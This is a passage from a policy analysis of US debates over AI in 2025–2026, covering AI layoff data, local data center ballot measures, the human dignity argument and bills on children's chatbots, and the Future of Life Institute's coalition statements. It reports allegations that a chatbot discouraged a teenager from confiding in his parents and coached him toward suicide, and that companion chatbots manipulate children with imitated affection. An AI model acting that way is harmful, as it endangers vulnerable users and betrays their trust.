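It is also unclear whether employers can count these jobs accurately. *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a review by the AI policy research organization GovAI, questioned whether anyone can reliably attribute a layoff to AI. In 2025 New York began asking employers who file legally required layoff notices whether AI was a reason, and in the following year no notice cited it, according to Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026). Either AI was not causing layoffs in New York or employers were not admitting it.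 A federal law that also relied on employers to admit it could produce official figures that understate the problem.

### What the employment figures show

Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that tracks announced job cuts, found that employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts from January to November 2026, or 21 percent of all cuts. The figure for the same months of 2025 was 54,694. The practice has spread beyond technology companies, with insurers and makers of consumer products also citing AI for cuts in November.

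The count is the best evidence for alarm, but it records the reasons employers give for layoffs. A company with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that it is modernizing. Ocasio-Cortez's figure of 54,000 closely matches Challenger's total for 2025, but she said AI caused the layoffs, when employers had only claimed it did. Even if every employer was right, 142,393 jobs is less than 0.1% of the country's total of about 160 million jobs.

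Witnesses at Banks's hearing mostly played down the danger of mass unemployment, according to *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (Sen. Jim Banks's office, 2026). Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus think tank said the evidence "does not yet show broad AI-driven employment loss". For young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI, she saw more signs of slower hiring than of layoffs, and some of the slowdown may have started before the main generative AI models came out. Two other witnesses worried that if AI takes over the tasks beginners learn on, workers may never gain the experience they need for senior jobs.

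Hawley's warning that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent within five years is a forecast he attributed to unnamed experts. Current labor statistics neither support it nor rule it out, because they reflect the effects of today's systems and can't show what employers would do with superintelligence. An advocate can honestly say this, but claiming that mass unemployment has already arrived gives a skeptical staff member an easy reason to dismiss the rest of the argument.

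### Data centers as the local version

Many people live near the site of a proposed data center, a large building full of computers. Data centers can use enormous amounts of electricity and, depending on their design, water, and some replace farmland. Opponents complain that a rich company profits while its neighbors bear the burden, which is the economic argument on a smaller scale. Jamil Davis, who organizes voters in northern Florida for the group Black Voters Matter, told Capital B that utility bills and data centers came up "almost every time" he knocked on a door.

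Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez tried to turn this local anger into national legislation. Their AI Data Center Moratorium Act would stop companies from building new AI data centers or upgrading existing ones until Congress passed a law that protected the public from unsafe AI, shared the economic gains with workers and prevented higher electricity prices and environmental damage. It would also ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar protections. The moratorium would last until a new law "expressly terminates" it, according to text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*.

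The bill has drawn support from only one side of Congress, and that side is divided over it. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine cosponsors, all Democrats (*Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office, 2026). Warner, who had worked with Hawley on job losses, called the proposal "idiocy", according to Axios. In Maine, the Democratic governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a pause on data center construction that the legislature had passed (MultiState, 2026).

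Republicans are divided as well. Trump has said communities that reject data centers will end up "backwards and poor", but Hawley and some other Republicans have worried about rising electricity rates, according to Fortune (2025). Husted had supported tracking AI layoffs. In Ohio's Senate race, his Democratic opponent, Sherrod Brown, still called him "the face of data centers" in an advertisement and beat him by about five points, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).

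### What voters decided in November 2026

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and favored limits in 40 of them, according to the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia (Bonatesta 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. In the remaining case, voters in Harwood, North Dakota, rejected a new review requirement.

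Only five of these measures were full bans on data centers. Twelve were partial bans, three were six-month pauses, and nine of the 40 results came from non-binding questions. Some accounts overstated what the votes did. Capital B, for example, reported that, outside Harwood, voters had either banned data centers or halted all planned ones.

Sanders told the Senate on 2 December that 46 out of 47 communities had voted for limits, according to Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence 'a national emergency' in Senate speech*. His numbers match Ballotpedia's if they include six votes from earlier in the year, but Ballotpedia counts measures rather than communities, and four of the measures were in Wilmington, Ohio.

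The day before Sanders spoke, about 65 percent of roughly 1,000 voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved bonds for a $6.6 billion data center, according to the Arkansas Advocate's *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (2026). The developer, Serverfarm, had opened an office in town and given $150,000 to the school district. Debra Hobbs, a former Republican legislator who led opposition to the bonds, thought this spending had helped win people over. Supporters pointed to more than 200 permanent jobs. Clarksville is one small town against 40 results the other way, but its vote suggests that some opposition depends on the terms a developer offers.

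### Why these were not votes on superintelligence

Sanders called the November results an "unmistakable message" and went on to ask for a ban on superintelligence (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). But voters were deciding on data centers, not superintelligence. Many of the measures, especially in the Midwest, capped a data center's power demand, typically at 25 megawatts (The National Law Review, 2026, *Data Centers on the Ballot*). Such a cap applies equally to computers that train a frontier model and those that store family photographs. A company that loses a vote can also build in another county, so the same model may still get trained.

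In March 2026 technology executives promised the White House that they would pay for the electricity their data centers use, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If they keep that promise, people who voted for limits because of household bills may drop their opposition, but it would not address the concerns of those who fear losing control of AI.

Polls can hide the same difference. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that a majority of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers mattered a great deal in deciding their vote. The question combined the two, so a voter angry about a power line and a voter afraid of extinction could give the same answer.

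Local limits on new data centers may not reduce economic concentration, and they could enrich some of the companies that rent data centers to Big Tech. The National Law Review told investors that such limits could protect existing data centers from competition and allow their owners to charge higher rents.

An advocate can still use the November results as evidence that voters will act against an AI project when they think it will hurt them. But to justify a ban on superintelligence, the advocate also needs an argument about safety. Sanders has moved toward that argument. His December speech mentioned jobs, but he said his greatest concern was the future of the human race. *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency on Senate floor* (Curi, 2026) described his new strategy as centered on human survival.

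### Economic laws and catastrophic risk

A company could report every layoff, pay a higher tax and build its own power plant while continuing to work on superintelligence. The economic argument appeals to lawmakers who find talk of extinction implausible, but after voting to require one of these measures, they may believe they have dealt with AI. Advocates whose main concern is catastrophe would then have to ask them for a second difficult vote.

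The moratorium bill is meant to avoid this by making construction wait for safety rules as well as economic ones. But Congress would decide when those rules were good enough, and the sponsors have described the safety condition differently. In March, Sanders's office said the rules must prevent products that threaten "the future of humanity". In June, the corresponding line in a release from Ocasio-Cortez's office referred to "long-term economic and social stability", although she spoke of existential harm elsewhere in the release. A Congress under pressure to let building resume could pass strong protections for wages and electricity bills but a weak safety test.

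Sharing the profits could also make AI development harder to stop. If the government owned part of the AI companies and paid every American a yearly dividend, a pause would reduce the dividend, and members of Congress would have to explain the smaller check to voters.

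## The argument from human dignity

A yearly dividend could replace lost wages but not the work itself. A nursing home could replace its night nurses with AI-run robots that never drop a patient, while giving the nurses full pay for life and charging residents less. Nobody would have lost control of an AI system, no foreign rival would have gained anything, and ordinary people would have received the money. Someone could still object that an old man who wakes up frightened should have a person to sit with him, and that the nurses have lost work in which other people needed them.

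Advocates of the human dignity argument hold that some uses of AI, or replacing people with it, wrong human beings regardless of the economic gain. They apply the argument to work, care, art, friendship and moral decisions. Better engineering would weaken the argument about loss of control, and sharing the profits would weaken much of the argument about economic concentration, but neither would answer this objection. Advocates have difficulty, however, explaining what the wrong is when nobody is poorer or in danger.

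### Four sources of the idea

Jews and Christians teach that God made human beings in his image, so a person's worth does not depend on intelligence or usefulness. Secular humanists reach a similar conclusion without God. Many follow the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who held that we must never treat people merely as means to our own ends. A company that designs a companion chatbot to pretend to love a lonely customer so that he keeps paying would break Kant's rule, even if the customer enjoyed the conversations.

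The labor movement finds dignity in skilled work, fair treatment and a say in how the job is done. Conservatives who care most about family and community worry about the ties between people. If neighbors no longer need each other for advice or company, a town's community can break down even though everyone in it chose freely.

| Source | What AI could take from people | Typical request |
|---|---|---|
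| Religious teaching | Respect for them as God's creatures | Rules that put human worth ahead of profit |
| Secular humanism | The habit of thinking and choosing for themselves | Bans on deception, and a human decision in serious cases |
| Labor movement | Skilled work and a say in it | Jobs that the law reserves for people, and bargaining over new technology |
| Family and community conservatism | Relationships and duties to one another | Age limits, and bans on products that imitate relationships |

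The Teamsters union, for example, has backed state bills to require a trained human operator in heavy self-driving trucks. Part of its argument is that such trucks are unsafe without one, and a good safety record would answer only that part.

These traditions don't always agree. A 2023 resolution of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, based people's worth on their being made in God's image, not on what they do. On that view, losing a job to a machine can't reduce anyone's worth. An advocate can reply that an employer may fail to respect a person's worth without reducing it, but this is a weaker claim than that AI takes away people's dignity.

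### Hawley and Murphy

Josh Hawley gave the best-known political version of the argument on 4 September 2025, at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington. He criticized transhumanism, the project of moving beyond natural human limits, including death. He said its goal was to replace what is common with something else, "which means replacing common people" (Adams, 2025, *Hawley Decries Transhumanism as Elitists’ Contempt for Common People*).

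Senator Josh Hawley said that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *ICYMI*, 2025). He argued that the American republic rests on the worth and liberty of the common man, that transhumanists reject his worth, and that AI threatens his liberty by giving more power to people who already have the most. He also defended human limits as good in themselves. He said that suffering teaches compassion and that people who know they are "creatures—not gods" will not let any class of men rule over them.

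Much of the speech was about economics. According to UnHerd (2025), Hawley spoke of truckers and cashiers losing their work to machines and warned of a "new kind of caste system". His requests to Congress, as his office described them, were narrower. He wanted technical standards to stop chatbots from harming minors and serious consideration of age checks for users, both of which a senator could support without having any opinion about transhumanism.

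Some critics on the right thought Hawley was wrong to focus on transhumanism. The American Conservative called it "a fringe notion" that worries conservatives more than it should. Faster, Please!, a newsletter that favors rapid technological progress, objected that he had portrayed the AI revolution as mostly a plot by Silicon Valley elites. They have a point, since a supermarket owner with no transhumanist beliefs can replace cashiers to save money. But if replacing people wrongs them, it does so whatever the owner's motive, so Hawley could have made his case without discussing transhumanists.

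In June 2026, Hawley (2026) described AI in *Hawley Op-Ed* as "a tool that can be used for good or for ill." He said that work is more than wages, calling it a vocation through which a person supports a family and earns a place in society. He therefore rejected a universal basic income: "Pay a man to do nothing, and you have not solved his problem."

Retired people and parents who raise children at home earn no wages, but few people would say they lack a calling. If callings can be unpaid, a basic income might free people to follow them. Hawley's objection is strongest against a future in which people have money but nobody needs them for anything, which he feared when he cited Bill Gates's prediction that humans would not be needed "for most things".

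Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, has made a similar case since before most of Congress was discussing superintelligence. In an essay about social media, Murphy (2023) predicted "spiritual loss" as people "outsource countless human functions to computers". He asked whether people find fulfillment only when they do the work of searching and discovering for themselves. By "spiritual" he seems to mean a sense of purpose more than any religious doctrine. He told mayors, in remarks that were not about AI, that the country was having "a crisis of meaning" (Office of Senator Chris Murphy).

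In a 2025 speech in Paris, Senator Chris Murphy warned of young people becoming more isolated "as robot friends replace real friends" (Office of Senator Chris Murphy, *Murphy Delivers Speech on Dangers of Unregulated AI During CODEL to Europe*). At a hearing on AI in classrooms, he told witnesses that children had already outsourced friendship and "even outsourced moral advice" to machines. He asked about having experts approve AI products for schools to make sure they were meant to supplement a teacher's instruction, his office reported.

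The two senators make mostly the same arguments. But in Paris Murphy also called the Trump administration "fully captured by the AI industry", which few Republicans would repeat. The right is also divided over AI. On the day of Hawley's speech, Sam Altman thanked Trump for being a "pro-business, pro-innovation president" at a gathering just down the street, according to WORLD's *The right’s looming war over AI*.

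### What religious leaders have asked for

Pope Leo XIV made AI a theme of his papacy within days of his election in May 2025. He told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had responded to the first industrial revolution with *Rerum Novarum*, an 1891 letter on the rights and duties of workers and employers. He said AI posed new challenges for human dignity, justice and labor. He did not call for any particular law in that speech, but in January 2026, in his message for the Catholic Church's World Day of Social Communications, he warned about overly affectionate chatbots and supported regulation to protect people from becoming emotionally attached to them.

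In a public letter to Trump in May 2025, the evangelical leaders Samuel Rodriguez and Johnnie Moore asked that the country quickly develop AI tools to cure diseases and solve practical problems, but not build autonomous machines smarter than people. Their letter is one of the clearest religious requests to stop short of superintelligence. However, they objected to such machines because nobody knows how to control them, which is the argument about loss of control rather than the one about human dignity.

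In *Chatbot Companionship Will Make Our Loneliness Crisis Worse*, Russell Moore (2025), a columnist for the evangelical magazine Christianity Today, wrote about products that people already use. He argued that people want relationships without tension, while real intimacy requires more. He thought Christians were "sleepwalking" into a future of artificial friends and lovers. Readers could respond by changing how their families or churches behave, without any action by Congress.

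### Children and AI companions

Legislators have agreed most easily about dignity when the person at risk is a child. Hawley based much of his argument on the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who began using ChatGPT for homework, later confided in it and killed himself in April 2025. His parents allege that the chatbot discouraged him from telling them he was struggling and coached him toward suicide. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to crisis resources and people he trusted, according to First Things' *The Twisted Consequences of Chatbots*.

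Both accounts could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline and then continue the conversation that put the user at risk. For advocates of dignity, the problem begins before any such tragedy, when a company sells a child something that imitates affection. RAINN, an advocacy group that supports victims of sexual violence, complained in a statement released by Senator Richard Blumenthal's office that chatbots were "mimicking affection" and manipulating children.

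Hawley's main response is the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. The U.S. Senate's text of the bill, *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), lists as cosponsors 13 Democrats, including Murphy and Richard Blumenthal, and six Republicans, including Tom Cotton and Mike Lee. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026 as parents of children who had died or harmed themselves watched, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026).

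The 22–0 vote looks even more unusual given the disagreement over Hawley's other proposals. At a hearing on 30 September, he called for new AI rules, including liability for attacks by AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that this put him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

Other pairs of senators wrote bills on chatbots. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) described one from Utah Republican John Curtis and California Democrat Adam Schiff. News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) reported another from New Jersey Democrat Andy Kim and Ohio Republican Jon Husted.

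| Bill | Lead sponsors | What it would do | Progress in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Ban AI companions for minors and fine companies whose chatbots engage minors sexually or push them to harm themselves | Passed committee 22–0 in April |
| SAFE KIDS Act | Curtis (R), Schiff (D) | Set federal rules on child safety, privacy and parents' powers for chatbot companies | Introduced in June |
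| Companion chatbot bill | Kim (D), Husted (R) | Require safeguards for parents and prohibit chatbots from romantic interactions with children | Introduced in July |
| Kids Online Safety Act | Marsha Blackburn (R), Blumenthal (D) | Make online platforms take reasonable care to protect minors from listed harms | Passed committee by voice vote in August |

None of these bills had become law by early December. Both chambers considered laws on minors online during 2026 but enacted none, according to The National Law Review's *Making Sense of the Major Changes for Minors Online* (2026). Hawley said pressure from technology companies had kept the GUARD Act from a Senate floor vote.

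Legislators also disagreed about what the law should require. In June the House passed its own package, the KIDS Act, with votes from 162 Republicans and 104 Democrats, according to Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate*. It omitted the duty of reasonable care that Blackburn and Blumenthal considered essential, and several senators called the package "toothless", as Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported. But Rand Paul blocked the Senate bill shortly before the election recess because he thought the duty would push platforms to remove lawful speech.

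The agreement on children is weaker evidence for the dignity argument than it appears. The GUARD Act's five opening findings on why the law is needed mention sexual content, manipulation, addiction and self-harm, but not dignity. A senator who thinks adults should be free to befriend any machine they like can still vote for it. The vote therefore shows that both parties will protect children from chatbots, but not how many members think an artificial friend wrongs an adult.

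### Artists' work and likenesses

Some of artists' complaints about AI are about money and others are about dignity. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether a fee would settle the complaint. A novelist who objects that a company trained its AI on her books without paying her might accept a licensing fee. A singer who objects that someone used AI to make his voice sing words he never sang might refuse any fee for the use of his voice in a political advertisement.

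Hawley and Blumenthal's AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act of July 2025 would let people sue companies that use their copyrighted work or personal data without consent. Hawley also discussed the scraping of data to train language models in a speech that September, according to The Blaze's *'Transhumanist goals': Sen. Josh Hawley reveals shocking statistic about LLM data scraping*. The NO FAKES Act, which Blackburn, Thom Tillis, Amy Klobuchar and Delaware Democrat Chris Coons reintroduced in April 2025, would give everyone, famous or not, a right to control digital replicas of their own voice and likeness.

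Congress has already passed one law of this kind, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025. The act criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images, and became fully enforceable in the first half of 2026. Victims may lose no income, so Congress has shown that it will punish a wrong to a person even when the harm can't be measured in money.

Consent rules would do little for an artist who fears becoming unnecessary, because a company could pay for every recording it uses, imitate no living singer and still sell music that leaves singers without an audience. Murphy predicted in a 2023 essay that the machines that now find songs for people would soon create them too.

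### From dignity to superintelligence

A company could obey every bill in the table above, license all its training data and keep building superintelligence for adults. To justify a ban on grounds of human dignity, an advocate has to show that building superintelligence would itself violate human dignity, or that having it would unavoidably do so.

One version of the argument is that people should not try to make something superior to themselves. Hawley's remark about creatures and gods suggests this view. This version would justify banning even a perfectly safe system, but many voters don't share the belief behind it. Its defenders also need to explain why a machine that surpasses people at almost everything is an affront to human dignity when a calculator that surpasses them at arithmetic is not.

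A more practical argument is that cheap superintelligence would take away the roles people most wanted to keep. A hospital that used it would have lower costs than one that employed nurses, so the second hospital would have to copy the first or close. This argument supports a ban only if Congress could not protect those roles directly, for instance by requiring all hospitals to have a human nurse on every ward. The United States still uses juries, and would probably keep them even if software judged guilt more accurately. But the Constitution guarantees jury trials, while a future Congress could repeal a rule about nurses to save money.

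A third version of the argument appeals to self-government. Hawley wrote that AI is "in the end, a question of self-government". Suppose officials could switch off a superintelligence at any time but never did, because its advice was always better than their own judgment. Citizens would still vote, but their representatives would no longer decide anything. The obvious first remedy would be to limit government use of AI, so an advocate of a ban would have to argue that officials would get around those limits.

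A ban based on dignity would also last longer than one based on loss of control. People who fear losing control could accept superintelligence once it was proven safe, but that proof would not satisfy people who object to replacing human beings. The two groups can vote for the same bill now and disagree later about when to lift the ban.

Without one of these extra claims, concern for human worth supports only limits on particular products and uses. Hawley does not go further than that. His op-ed asks people to be neither "for" nor "against" AI, and he has called for testing frontier models.

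### Writing dignity into law

A common objection is that dignity has no precise definition. The US Constitution does not mention it, and a company facing a ban on "undignified" AI would not know what it could sell. The usual reply is that Congress can instead define the products it wants to restrict, as the GUARD Act does.

The original bill covered chatbots designed to simulate friendship, companionship or therapy, and it would have made users of every chatbot create an account and prove their age. The committee's amended version applies the account and age checks only to AI companions. It defines a companion by its behavior, such as persistently expressing affection for the user or claiming to be a sentient being while simulating a relationship. A company can test for such behavior more easily than it can prove what its designers intended.

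New York adopted a broader definition. On 28 October 2026 its Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a law that she said would keep minors away from chatbots that "pretend to be their friends, boyfriends and girlfriends", according to The Straits Times' *New York passes law restricting children’s use of AI chatbots*. A chatbot talking to a minor may not claim human feelings, flatter the minor, offer opinions as its own, or draw on what the minor said about their health or personal life in an earlier session, according to The Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026).

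The last rule would apply to a homework tutor that remembered a student's fear of exams from the day before and adjusted the lesson. "Flattery" could include telling her she had asked a good question. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins", according to the Associated Press's *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026). Courts can settle some of these questions after the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but until then companies may remove useful features to be safe.

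A federal law might leave such state experiments in place. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would override some state rules for AI developers but exempt protections for minors.

### Disagreement about dignity elsewhere

Republicans and Democrats both use the word "dignity" in debates about abortion, assisted dying and marriage, often on opposite sides. When the Supreme Court established a right to same-sex marriage in 2015, the majority said the couples were asking for equal dignity in the eyes of the law. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in dissent that the government can neither grant dignity nor take it away. An advocate who brings up human dignity with a legislator may therefore start an argument about one of these issues instead of AI.

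Such disagreements have already come up over the child protection bills. Massachusetts Democrat Ed Markey voted to advance the Kids Online Safety Act but worried that officials could use it against LGBTQ+ young people, Biometric Update reported. Legislators may disagree about whether the same measure protects teenagers or cuts them off from help.

People can support the same rule for different reasons, as Hawley and Murphy do. Supporters of a bill that bars companies from selling artificial girlfriends to 14-year-olds don't have to agree about marriage. The risk grows when the bill's text includes the reasons, or when it gives officials broad power to decide what respects human beings.

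### AI that cures disease

Concern for human dignity also applies to sick people. If AI could find a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, delaying AI would leave patients to lose their memories and independence, which most people would count among the worst losses. Murphy accepted in Paris that medical advances would "come more quickly" with AI.

Advocates usually reply that medicine doesn't need superintelligence, a distinction that Rodriguez and Moore's letter makes. This works well as an argument for banning AI companions for children, since such a ban delays no cure, but it is a weaker defense of a ban on superintelligence. Nobody knows which diseases narrower tools will be able to cure, and superintelligence could presumably cure more of them.

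An advocate of banning an AI system that could find cures must either argue that the system would be too dangerous to use, which is the loss-of-control argument, or tell patients that some cures should wait so that people keep their place in the world. A legislator whose mother has Alzheimer's might accept the first argument, but she would probably reject the second because it would mean putting a principle ahead of her mother.

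## Joining the arguments in one coalition

None of the four arguments has yet won over enough members of both parties, so some advocates have tried to unite the people who respond to each one. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from advanced technology, organized the two best-known attempts. Its founders include Max Tegmark, the physicist who spoke about superintelligence at the Capitol in April 2026. The institute published a one-sentence call to prohibit superintelligence in October 2025 and a declaration of 33 principles in March 2026.

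### The Statement on Superintelligence

Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the Statement's release on 22 October. The Statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in".

That sentence gives no reason for the prohibition. Mowshowitz (2025) reports in *New Statement Calls for Not Building Superintelligence* that an introduction above it mentions fears from all four arguments, including economic obsolescence, loss of dignity, loss of control, national security risks and extinction. People could therefore sign for their own reasons. Hardin quoted several signatories for the institute in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*.

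The computer scientist Stuart Russell said the Statement required only adequate safety measures for a technology that its developers think could cause extinction. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that grooms children and serves advertisements. Mark Beall, who had earlier told a House committee that superintelligence was a race nobody could win, wrote about hubris and "power without moral restraint". Other signers included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser.

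The signers also disagree about whether anyone should ever build superintelligence. Bengio described what scientists must work out to "safely advance" toward it, while the actor Stephen Fry called it "a frontier too far". The two conditions fit both views. The first leaves room for the safe development Bengio described, and the second lets the public refuse even a safe system, for instance because it would take over roles that people want to keep.

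The Statement does not specify which scientists count, how many of them must agree, or how to measure public buy-in. The level of public support depends heavily on which answers are counted. In a poll that the institute released with the Statement, 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. The least popular answer, support for the existing lack of regulation, drew 5 percent. Tegmark announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", counting everyone who did not choose that answer.

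The Statement eventually gathered more than 50,000 signatures, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signers the broadest group ever to sign a letter on AI safety. The number is small as a show of electoral strength, since it would come to about 115 people in each House district even if every signer were an American voter. The signers included Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat.

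### The New Orleans meeting

In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute brought about 90 people to a Marriott in New Orleans. According to Nguyen (2026), *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, the guests did not know who else was coming until they walked into the room. They met from 26 to 28 January, according to the institute's *Keep The Future Human* (2026), and came from organizations as different as the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank; the American Civil Liberties Union; and PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt frontier AI development.

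The institute invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, one of its directors, told Nguyen that this was a "very deliberate design choice", because the companies' size and money had eventually made their views dominant at other conferences. The institute had tried the opposite approach in 2017, when Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed its 23 principles for AI research. Both men went on to run companies that compete to build the most capable systems.

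Small workshops drafted the Declaration, and the New Orleans group ratified it. Even the least popular position had 94 percent approval among attendees. Because Tegmark had chosen whom to invite, this shows that he invited people who could agree, but it doesn't show that left and right generally agree about AI.

According to Richardson in *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the institute, opened the meeting by describing a "race to replace". The Declaration's preamble, which the institute wrote itself, uses the same phrase and warns that companies will replace people first as creators, caregivers and companions, and then in most jobs and decisions. The phrase provides a nearly complete frame in Entman's sense: the problem is replacement, the companies cause it, and the remedy is AI tools that people control.

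The phrase also lets supporters of different arguments use the same words for different things. It covers both a chatbot that replaces a teenager's friends and a superintelligence that replaces a government, but a law against the first would do nothing about the second.

### Which principles each partner could support

The institute published the Declaration on 4 March 2026. Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) contains 33 principles, but Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), an AFP report, gives the number as 34. The higher number may come from a draft that listed a principle about honest claims twice.

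| Theme | Closest argument | Examples of its principles | A signer with its own reason to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge (7 principles) | Loss of control | An off-switch, and no superintelligence until it is safe and the public agrees | Bengio, who fears losing control of AI |
| Avoiding concentration of power (6) | Economic concentration | No AI monopolies, no bailouts, shared prosperity | Progressive Democrats of America, a group on the party's left |
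| Protecting the human experience (7) | Human dignity | Protection of children, and no replacement of family, friends or faith communities | Institute for Family Studies, which promotes marriage and family life |
| Human agency and liberty (6) | Human dignity, and fear of domination | No legal personhood for AI, religious freedom, control over personal data | Congress of Christian Leaders, an evangelical group |
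| Responsibility and accountability for AI companies (7) | None in particular | Liability for developers, and criminal penalties for some executives | Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group |

The drafters worded some principles so that both left and right could accept them. In the one on monopolies, they object that monopolies "concentrate power, stifle innovation, and imperil entrepreneurship". A progressive can agree because of the first objection and a free-market conservative because of the other two. The principle doesn't specify who should prevent monopolies or how, so Elizabeth Warren could cite it to support antitrust cases, and Ted Cruz could cite it to oppose licenses that he thinks would protect the largest companies. Similarly, the principle on shared prosperity doesn't mention taxes, dividends or wages.

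The Declaration's principle on superintelligence repeats the Statement with one small change. Scientists must agree that the work "can" be done safely, rather than that it "will" be. This standard is easier to meet, because experts could agree that a safe method exists even if a particular company refuses to use it.

According to the document version of the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), signatories "agree with the spirit" of its principles, so signing does not commit them to every one. The Future of Life Institute first listed the AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of unions, as a signatory. The actual signatory was the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body, and The Verge corrected Nguyen's report. The Tech Institute issued a supplement with eight demands of its own, including stronger bargaining rights, copyright protection and civil rights for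 workers.

### What the Declaration leaves out

The preamble lists national security among the risks, but none of the themes is devoted to it, and no principle mentions China, chip exports or the theft of models. Joe Allen, who took part in the meeting and used to work for Bannon's show, told Nguyen that people had quickly agreed that AI alone should not control lethal weapons, but the closest principle covers only weapons of mass destruction.

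The principles also omit taxes, copyright, racial discrimination, the siting of data centers, and whether a federal law should override state laws. The drafters may have had several reasons, but most of these issues would have divided the signers, as racial discrimination in insurance divided Colorado's legislators.

The Declaration never uses the word "extinction", although the Statement's introduction did. It does keep the prohibition on superintelligence, the request that people who fear extinction care about most. But a senator who read only the Declaration would not learn that some signers think everyone on Earth could die.

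### Choices in building a coalition

When a coalition makes only one request, it is easy to tell who has agreed to it. A list of 33 principles gives each partner something to support, but it also lets a senator claim credit for doing very little. For example, a vote to label AI-generated images would support one principle without affecting the development of superintelligence. Wiblin expects that after another shocking incident, better-informed groups will unite behind the slogan "ban superintelligence", because politicians will then need a message they can explain to the public.

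Advocates disagree about whether to publish principles before they have a bill. Mowshowitz describes an exchange about the Statement between Tegmark and Dean Ball, a policy writer who had worked on AI in the Trump White House. Ball argued that any workable version of the prohibition "would not feel nice to sign", because enforcing it everywhere would take a global organization with almost unchecked power. (Such an organization would also fit badly with the Declaration's theme on concentrated power.) Tegmark answered that people had rightly demanded a ban on child labor without first defining "child" or "labor". Ball replied that limits on child labor are much easier to put into practice.

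Ball has the stronger argument on that last point, because an inspector can check a child's age, but there is no agreed way to tell when a model is getting close to superintelligence. Still, Tegmark's example shows that people can make a demand before working out the details. Principles help recruit partners, but members of Congress who are ready to act need a text to vote on.

Compromise wording can also fail to please the people it is meant for. Ball wrote that he objected to the Statement's condition about proving superintelligence safe, and that he would have stayed silent if the Statement had opposed superintelligence forever. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, was surprised, because he had assumed the condition was there to appeal to people like Ball. Mowshowitz doubts that Ball would really have stayed silent. Either way, advocates can avoid such surprises by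 showing a draft to a few skeptics before publishing it.

Partners also have to decide who will speak to which audience. Ekō, a campaign group with 23 million members worldwide, presents the Declaration as a fight against billionaires. Its petition, *Pro Human Declaration* (2026), accuses people like Musk and Altman of infiltrating the government to keep AI unregulated. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies told Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, that Silicon Valley and the federal government were pursuing a "transhumanist project" to supplant the human person and the family. Each speaker is probably more persuasive to their own side. But anyone can read both, and a Republican staff member who finds the petition may conclude that the Declaration belongs to the left.

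Industry allies make a coalition's warnings about AI more credible, but they also raise suspicion about its proposed remedies. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence warning about extinction that Altman and Dario Amodei signed. Their signatures made it harder to claim that outsiders had invented the danger. But when companies help choose the remedy, skeptics suspect them of designing rules that keep out competitors.

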